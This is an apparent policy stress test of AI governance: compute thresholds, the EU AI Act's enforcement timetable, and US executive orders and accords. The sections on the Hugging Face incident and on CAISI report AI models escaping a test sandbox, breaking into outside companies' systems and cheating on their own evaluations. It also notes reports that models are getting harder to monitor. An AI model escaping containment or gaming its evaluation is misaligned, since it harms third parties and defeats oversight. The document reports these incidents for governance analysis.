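Defenders of thresholds accept most of these weaknesses. The GovAI paper *Training Compute Thresholds* and the Institute for Law and AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* both treat a threshold only as a first filter. The GovAI paper calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk that should never determine on its own what a developer must do. Under such a system, the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold would have to do some paperwork and testing but could still release it.

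Without a first filter, the authority would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities. Transformer argues that this would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that almost certainly lack them, and that only the largest companies could afford to comply. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, about ten times as many as the 33 above 10²⁵. A legislature that lowered its threshold a hundredfold to include models like DeepSeek's would have created roughly ten times as much work, much of it for smaller developers.

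Transformer also answered the objection that reasoning models such as o1 make training compute a poor guide. It said lawmakers could count reinforcement learning and even inference compute, or extend the duty to any model about as capable as those above the threshold. It conceded that the last option is "a bit of a fudge". That option would require someone to first measure the capability of models below the threshold, which brings back some of the testing that the threshold was meant to avoid.

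The defence is convincing for the first model to reach a new dangerous ability. That model will probably come from one of the companies that spend the most on compute, and Epoch AI and its co-authors expect this to continue, even though they criticise how rules count compute. The defence is much weaker for the developers who follow. Transformer acknowledged this limit in a note, saying it was discussing how to detect the first appearance of an ability, not how to deal with it in the long term.

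### Where the threshold breaks

In the worked example, the authority notices a newcomer's model as long as the efficiency gain is less than 50-fold. At exactly 50-fold, the model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the EU's presumption applies only above that figure. The general breakpoint is C ÷ T, where C is the compute required for the ability today and T is the threshold. It falls by a factor of g each year, so a tester should recalculate it regularly.

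A compute threshold covers anyone who trains a model above it, including companies the authority has never heard of. It may not cover people who add a scaffold, spend more on inference or modify a downloaded model, so the rule can fail even if training costs don't drop.

The breakpoint is much lower if the test is whether the authority can act in time. Suppose the legislature needs two years to change the threshold. At g = 3, a sudden gain of about 5.6-fold leaves exactly two years (50 ÷ 3² = 5.6), and anything larger leaves too little time. Without a shock, the threshold lasts two years only if g is no higher than about 7, the square root of 50. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold is above that, so ordinary progress may defeat a threshold that only a legislature can change.

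Lowering the threshold can still change the outcome as long as the dangerous ability requires a large cluster. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough. A card that completes 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year of continuous use. If the requirement starts at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the formula gives about 11 years for it to fall to that level at g = 3, and just over five years at g = 10. It could take considerably longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that small training runs gain less from better methods.

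## Testing the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can respond to a shock without waiting for new legislation. It can change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, impose the strictest duties on a model below it, and order a company to take a model off the European market. Whether the Act still works after a shock depends on how quickly the Commission can use these powers and whether they apply to whoever has the model.

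The Act passes this test if the Commission learns of a model's new dangerous ability, and can make whoever controls the model hold the model back, before it harms anyone outside the company that built it. The standard is demanding because no company needs permission to release a general-purpose model in Europe. But the Act's strictest duties exist to prevent large-scale harm, so it would be odd to count an order that arrives after the harm as a success.

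### How a model comes under the strictest duties

Under Article 51 (consolidated text, European Commission website), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The company that develops the model and puts it on the market, which the Act calls the provider, can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

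Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition or the day the provider knows that it will. Companies plan the computing power for large training runs well in advance, so the notice can arrive months before the model is finished. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, and it gives little information about what the model will be able to do.

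The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. A provider that objects must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

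Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the same exemption in the transparency rules of the EU's code of practice. *Article 55* also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks from their development, release and use, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

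The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce these duties in four ways.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It sets the deadline for each request |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it, including source code | It must consult the AI Board of national representatives first |
| 93 | Request mitigation measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Mitigation requires an evaluation that raised serious concern |
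| 101 | Fine the provider | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

The code of practice turns the general duties into specific steps. Signing it is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed, but PPC Land reported that Meta refused. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives signatories two days to report that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for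 a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts on the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

### From a new ability to an order

When progress is steady, the code gives the AI Office considerable warning, because the office can read about an expected ability before any model has it. Signatories estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of systemic risk. They also write a Model Report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards, how they intend to develop it over the next six months, and how later models may differ. They normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

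After a capability jump, those forecasts are wrong. The provider doesn't have to send the new model's report until the day it puts the model on the market, and it can take up to 15 more business days if it sends a shorter interim report. The incident deadlines apply after something has gone wrong, and the code sets no similar deadline for an alarming internal test result.

Suppose a company first sees a dangerous ability in an internal test on day 0, begins using the model internally, and releases it on day 90. Once the Commission knows about the ability, its procedure takes 67 days: two to send an information request, 14 to get an answer, seven to consult the Board and obtain access, 30 to evaluate the model, and 14 (10 working days) for the company to comment on the planned order.

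Only the comment period is based in law. It comes from the EU's market surveillance regulation, whose procedural safeguards the AI Act extends to model providers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The other figures are assumptions, because the Act sets no deadlines for the Commission, and some are optimistic. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet again in early March, so the seven-day figure is realistic only if the Commission can consult the Board between meetings.

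The Commission seems to have a faster route under Article 93, which lets it restrict a model's availability wherever this is "necessary and appropriate" and does not expressly require an evaluation first. EU law also lets authorities skip the period for comments in urgent cases. The table allows two days for such an order.

| How the Commission learns of the ability | Day it learns | Urgent order on release | Order on internal use, after an evaluation |
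| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company volunteers its test result | 0 | Day 2 | Day 67 |
| The company discovers on day 20 that the model has broken into another firm, and reports it on time | 25 | Day 27 | Day 92 |
| The company sends its Model Report on release day | 90 | Day 92 | Day 157 |

The Commission can finish the full procedure before release only if it learns of the ability by day 23. If it relies on the Model Report, even an urgent order comes two days after the public gets access.

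The table has separate columns because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market and would not stop a company from using an unreleased model on its own computers. To change that use, the Commission would have to request mitigation measures. It would need to carry out an evaluation first, and Article 92 requires it to consult the Board before doing so. In the second case, a company could keep using the model for 67 days after reporting the break-in.

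The size of the jump matters more for the evaluation than for the paperwork. After an 18-month jump, 30 days might not be enough to design new tests. After a four-year jump, staff with no way to assess the model would struggle to show the "serious and substantiated concern" that mitigation requires. The power to restrict the model's availability on the market would remain, since it doesn't depend on an evaluation.

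The code deals better with a model that improves after release. A provider must update its Model Report if more training, new tools or more computing power per answer materially change what the model can do. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before offering the improved version to customers.

An outside firm that builds better software around the model doesn't have the same duty. The AI Office is also gaining enforcement powers over some AI systems, as distinct from models, but in November the Commission was still consulting on the procedure for using them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

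### Whether the duties apply before release

The timetable assumes that the Act covers unreleased models, but lawyers disagree about whether it does. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for those purposes, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. If these exclusions apply, a company could use an unreleased model for months without any duty to assess or report what it does.

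The Commission's guidelines, however, support the broad reading, that the Act also covers a model before its release. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and the provider must keep documentation up to date throughout. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that any later development of that run by the same provider belongs to the same model, before or after release. The Act itself also supports this reading. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify can arise before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release.

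The broad reading works best for a model that eventually goes on sale, because a company that had to assess the risks before release can hardly claim that its duties began on release day. It works less well for a prototype that the company never intends to sell, because it may never have a "provider" in the legal sense. But if the prototype came from the same pre-training run as a product already on the market, the guidelines suggest that both are versions of one model.

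The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The Act's definition of real-world testing describes a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, so it doesn't fit an accidental escape well, even though the consequences for the victim are just as real.

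### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test environment used a previously unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

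One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, argues that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. But OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the event probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before release. DIGITAL SME has the stronger case for Sol, and Küsters for the prototype, unless both models came from the same pre-training run.

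OpenAI reported the incident anyway. On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Anthropic's was a separate case in which its models had gained access to outside systems. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* linked to its earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. This suggests that OpenAI took the reporting duty seriously, but a company may also report an incident as a precaution, without conceding that the law requires it.

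The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests did not go to every provider, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained that officials had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

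By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

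The Act would have failed this test under any interpretation, because the Commission heard about the models after they had broken into another company. But the break-in happened before the enforcement powers began, so the months since then are more informative. The worked example allows 16 days to send an information request and get an answer. On 24 November, 92 days after the first formal requests, the Commission was still gathering information about the incidents. If that stage took 92 days, the full procedure would take 143 days instead of 67. However, OpenAI had contained its models by then, so officials had less reason to hurry than they would during an attack.

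The Commission says it has the powers it needs. "The AI Act is fully enforced", its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September, adding that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogue, in which officials question a provider and press it to improve while holding formal powers in reserve.

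This approach has advantages in a sudden crisis. A company that talks to the AI Office every week may mention an alarming result long before its Model Report is due, which would put the Commission in the first row of the table. But the approach depends on the provider's goodwill. A provider that disputed the Act's scope could refuse to answer and challenge a fine in court, and the model would be obsolete by the time judges settled the meaning of Article 2(8). In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were still contesting the Act's reach.

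### Stolen and downloaded weights

If a company's model weights leak, the Act may apply to the company that lost them but not to the people who have them. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A thief hasn't developed the model, and someone who anonymously posts the files for free probably isn't placing them on the market, because the Act counts only supply "in the course of a commercial activity" (quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*).

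If thieves steal a model that a company has already released, the company remains its provider. It must report the theft, and the Commission can fine it if its security was inadequate. If thieves steal a model before release, the model may have no provider under the narrow reading of the Act. The guidelines' broad reading would at least preserve the developer's duties, so the dispute about scope matters as much for leaks as for capability jumps.

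A deliberate open release is easier to classify. The developer is a provider if it places the model on the EU market, and if the model has systemic risk, the provider has the full set of duties whatever the licence. It must finish its risk assessment before release and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the Model Report by release day, when people can start downloading the weights. A provider that follows the code has to confirm its general safety framework at least two weeks before release, but that document describes procedures and doesn't have to include the new model's test results.

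A recall then achieves little. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it, and a provider can't do any of these to a downloaded copy. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission can't use it to order a hosting company or a hospital to stop using the model. Other laws, such as those on trade secrets and illegal online content, may help remove copies from platforms that cooperate.

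Under the guidelines, somebody who modifies a downloaded model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification. In the earlier example, a company downloaded a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and added 3 × 10²⁴ of its own. The addition is 37.5 percent of the original, so the company becomes a provider.

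The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it is a poor guide to danger. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero greatly improved the model's mathematical ability with about a fifth of the compute used in pretraining. An outsider who did the same to a downloaded model would stay below one third. Removing the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests usually takes far less compute. The limit also rises with the compute used to train the original model. If that was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier could use up to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP without becoming a provider, almost 17 times the threshold for systemic risk.

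### Designation and delegated acts

The Act handles a cost collapse better than a rule based only on compute would. A model with high-impact capabilities counts as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, so its provider has to notify the Commission. If the provider doesn't, perhaps because it hasn't compared its model with the best ones, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk. This power is meant for models like DeepSeek's R1, which came close to the frontier with well under half of the threshold compute.

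Designation has no fixed waiting period, and Parliament and the member states can't veto it. But it applies to one model at a time, and somebody has to notice the model first. It also depends on a comparison with the most advanced models. If a cost collapse lets dozens of small developers reproduce a dangerous ability that the frontier reached two years ago, their models may be as dangerous as the first one was, yet no longer match the most advanced. The Commission can consider other criteria, such as how many businesses use the model, but an obscure developer's model probably wouldn't meet those either.

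To cover all such developers at once, the Commission would have to lower the threshold by a delegated act, which changes specified details of a law without repeating the full legislative process. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect only if neither objects, and it can do so sooner if both announce early that they won't object.

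The Commission also has to consult national experts, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. If it took two months to prepare the draft and one to collect and consider comments, the new threshold would apply six months after the Commission decided to start, or nine with an extension, compared with two years for an ordinary law.

In 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* promised continuous monitoring so that the Act's compute threshold would keep singling out the most advanced models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July, which includes a recent package of amendments to the Act, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

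The pressure to update the threshold comes mostly from too many models exceeding it, rather than too few. Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The independent experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter had assumed only about five to 15 providers would have these duties. They asked the Commission to consider updating the threshold, adding measures based on capability, and giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

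### Staff and self-declarations

Every step in the timetable requires staff. When the enforcement powers began, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but not whether any were already among the 36. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also advised the Commission to copy the UK AI Security Institute's faster hiring and higher pay.

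If a full evaluation takes four people a month, a unit of 36 people could run nine at a time, provided it did nothing else. If a cost collapse produced 20 models to evaluate at once, the unit would need three months to evaluate them all. Outside contractors would help, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the AI Office has prepared a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance. But contractors need time to start, and after a capability jump governments and companies would compete for the same few experts.

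With so few staff, the AI Office relies heavily on what providers tell it. In a November open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results itself. They also urged the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

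The code requires providers to send at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, supply more on request, and explain why if they used no independent evaluator. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These checks make it riskier for a company to lie about tests it has run, but they help less when it never thought to run a test, which is the more likely problem after a capability jump.

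The drafting experts complained in 2025 that it was nobody's job at the AI Office to track developments at the frontier. This may be improving, as in November 2026 the office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to one of the Act's advisory bodies. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews (2026) that enforcement should not be "headline-driven" and concentrate only on cyberattacks and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights. A large shock would make that neglect hard to avoid, since the same small team would have to deal with the emergency.

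### The Act's breakpoints

For a capability jump, the breakpoint depends on the date of the last Model Report, which covers about the next six months. On the day a provider sends the report, a jump of up to six months of normal progress would produce a model roughly like the one it describes. By the day before the next report, almost any jump would surprise the AI Office. Epoch AI's central estimate puts Claude Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, which is further than even a new report would cover. Without a forecast, the Act can pass the test only if the company volunteers the result early enough (67 days before release for the full procedure) and the model does no harm during internal use in the meantime.

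Theft of the weights has no breakpoint, as with the invented reporting rule. For a planned open release, the breakpoint is 67 days between the Commission's first question and the release, or 143 days if the Commission gathers information as slowly as it did in the autumn. A provider may notify the Commission months before finishing training, so officials could start in time, but only if they treat the notification as a reason to begin asking questions and don't wait for the Model Report.

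The delegated act makes a large difference in a cost collapse. The table shows how large a sudden efficiency gain could be and still leave time to lower the threshold. It uses the earlier example, in which a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the EU threshold. As before, g is the yearly efficiency gain that continues after the shock.

| Time needed to lower the threshold | Largest sudden gain at g = 3 | Largest sudden gain at g = 10 |
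| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months, by delegated act | 29-fold | 16-fold |
| 9 months, with an extended objection period | 22-fold | 9-fold |
| 2 years, by ordinary legislation | 5.6-fold | Fails without a shock |

If the Commission first raised the threshold to 10²⁶ to keep the number of regulated models manageable, these figures would all fall by a factor of ten. Even if the delegated act took only six months, a gain of more than 2.9-fold at g = 3, or 1.6-fold at g = 10, would then leave too little time. The figures also assume that the Commission starts work on the day of the shock. Experts and governments had already asked it to update the threshold by April 2026, but in late July the threshold was still the one lawmakers chose in 2023.

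## Testing US federal arrangements and state laws

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models off the market within hours. The European Commission has said it could do the same but has not yet done so. The US government relied on export law because no federal AI statute set out when officials should intervene or gave them the power to do so. Federal oversight of frontier models consists of testing agreements, an executive order and a signed pledge, and developers can decline all three. California and New York have laws that bind developers, but neither state can stop a release.

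As with the EU's AI Act, an arrangement or law passes if the authority gets a dangerous model held back before it harms outsiders. The federal order has the more modest aim of giving the government and the operators of critical infrastructure time to prepare before a powerful model spreads, so a tester should also record whether they get that time.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it major new models before and after their public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and CAISI renegotiated the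 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see everything the model can do. CAISI can also test in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. In 2025 the Commerce Department told it to concentrate on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

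These agreements give CAISI information but no authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the agency. Meta was not one of the five companies with agreements in May, and one of its models later broke into another company's systems during a safety test.

CAISI is also small and unsettled. CNN reported that it had about 30 staff and less than $15 million in annual funding. One director lasted days in April, the next resigned within months, and the head of NIST now fills in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House will soften its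 findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more money and attention.

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews while they carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without those reports, hospitals and banks would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them after a capability jump.

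### Executive Order 14409 step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models sets up a procedure with four steps:

1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) builds a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.
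3. A developer may ask about a model it is still building. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

The 30 days end before the first outside company gets the model, which could be weeks before the public gets it. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

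A developer can't opt out of the first two steps, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted, because the NSA doesn't need permission to set a standard. But the designation creates no duty, and there is no enforcement power. The other three of the five parts of a rule are present: the trigger is a test result, the covered actor is any developer that volunteers, and the clock is 30 days at most.

The order also told the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse doesn't depend on any developer handing over a model, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

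### The August framework and the September accord

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. They met the deadline in August but didn't publish the resulting framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September.

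People who attended briefings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Officials from several agencies conduct the review together. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access.

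The limit on employees is unusual. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) connected it with internal deployment, which many earlier proposals had overlooked. But officials asked companies to submit models that were close to launch, so a company could use a model internally for months before submitting it and face restrictions only in the final month.

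On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed on four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and whether models break into other systems.

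The accord is broader than the executive order, since it covers biology and starts during training. But it creates no legal duty, and Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't require companies to tell the government when they find a dangerous ability. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The outside audit may be the weakest layer. The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

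### The power to block outside the order

The government's strongest power so far came from a different law. A Commerce Department letter that reached Anthropic on 12 June required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version for general use. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department can send such a letter without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires.

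Sacks said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a narrow method that exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Export law controls the transfer of technology, but a customer who sends a question to a model never receives its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law didn't cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees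 in Canada has asked a court to cancel the directive.

Even if the courts uphold this power, it is poorly suited to the scenarios in this stress test. The letter restricted foreigners' access, and American customers lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. A company that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and its American staff could have kept using the model internally. The government also intervened after Fable was already on sale, and only because another company had raised the alarm.

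### A jump in cyber ability

The order's trigger handles a jump in cyber capability better than a compute threshold does. A closed model trained as cheaply as DeepSeek's R1 would fall outside the EU's compute-based presumption, but the NSA would judge it on its hacking ability. A model that makes a larger jump is also easier to recognise, because its results exceed the standard by more.

On the timetable used for the EU, a company first sees the dangerous ability on day 0 and releases the model on day 90. A company that takes part fully gives the government access on day 60, a month before the EU's AI Office would receive its Model Report. If the evaluation takes 30 days, officials get the results on release day and could send a letter like the one in June within hours.

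This leaves no spare time, and the order allows only "up to" 30 days, so a company can offer 10. A 30-day evaluation would then end 20 days after the release. Even with the full 30 days, an 18-month jump could push the end of the evaluation past the release, because staff might need to design new tests first. The breakpoint is therefore the jump at which the evaluation takes longer than the access period the company has granted. A 90-day review would have left far more time.

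The timetable also depends on nothing going wrong before day 60. An internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in might never enter the 30-day review. The order lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but the later request for models close to launch discourages early consultation.

The order also has no provision for another review when a developer improves a cleared model by connecting it to better tools or setting hundreds of copies to work together. CAISI's agreements do allow testing after release, so CAISI may notice the change if it tests the improved system, but somebody would still have to act on what it finds.

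### Jumps outside the benchmark

A model could become much better at helping people make biological weapons without becoming better at hacking. The NSA's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so the director would have no basis for designating the model. Officials could try to interpret the framework's undefined phrase about national security risks broadly enough to include it, but they would be doing so during an emergency.

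General-purpose models often improve in many fields at once, which gives some protection. A model that suddenly made 18 months of progress in every field would probably qualify under the rule because of its cyber skills, and evaluators might then test its biological capabilities too. CAISI could also test for biological risks under its own agreements. The rule fails most clearly when a company trains a specialised biological model that is poor at programming.

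Automated AI research poses a different problem, because a company can benefit from it without releasing anything. If a model starts to design better successors, the company has a strong reason to keep it in house, and without a planned release, the 30-day period before release never starts. The accord's internal controls apply during training, so the company's board might learn of the change, but the company would decide whether to tell the government. At 20 times the normal pace of progress, the model that officials received on day 60 would differ greatly from the one the company was using on day 90.

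### Leaks, open releases and newcomers

The government's 30-day review would not cover a stolen model, because nobody would submit one. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target, so the review might slightly raise the risk of a leak.

The framework fails just as quickly when tested against a foreign open release, because it excludes open models. Nolan noted that these include the models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Some American open-weight developers complain that they don't know whether they could submit a model, and they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

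The review can also shorten the defenders' head start. In the earlier example, software maintainers lost a month waiting for access. A 30-day government review can cause the same delay unless officials let trusted partners start using the model on the first day.

After a leak, the clearinghouse is the most useful part of the order because its members can distribute fixes no matter who holds the weights. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, though prosecution usually happens after the harm is done.

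A cost collapse would bring in developers who have made no commitments. The NSA's standard would apply to a start-up's model as much as to OpenAI's, but the start-up wouldn't know the standard, because the government shares it only "as appropriate". According to Axios, companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out of the framework. If 20 of them volunteered anyway, and each evaluation took four people a month, as in the EU example, CAISI's 30 staff could run seven evaluations at a time. They would need three months to finish, even if they stopped all their other work. The federal arrangement has no numerical breakpoint for falling costs, because one capable developer outside the group is enough to defeat it.

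### The argument over cooperation

In the order, the administration credits America's lead in AI to the industry's talent and to its own refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It wants to work with companies to protect computer systems. The best evidence for this approach is the access companies give CAISI. A company that sees the government as a partner may hand over a model without its safeguards, explain how it works and fix a problem the same week, while one expecting a fine may provide only what the law requires. Negotiators can also revise an agreement faster than Congress can amend a statute.

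The arrangement has critics on both sides of the debate over regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants binding rules, objects that only the companies know what is in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than President Biden's policy. Both complaints are partly about secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the decision to classify the tests. Secrecy does help a stress test in one way, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen.

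In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

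A sudden jump in capability makes this criticism more serious. Any set of tests can miss a new kind of attack, and if one office both designs the tests and reads the results, anything it overlooks affects both. The article concedes that the proposed assessors would add time. A 30-day window leaves little room for that, so they would help most by checking the tests before a shock, when a delay does less harm.

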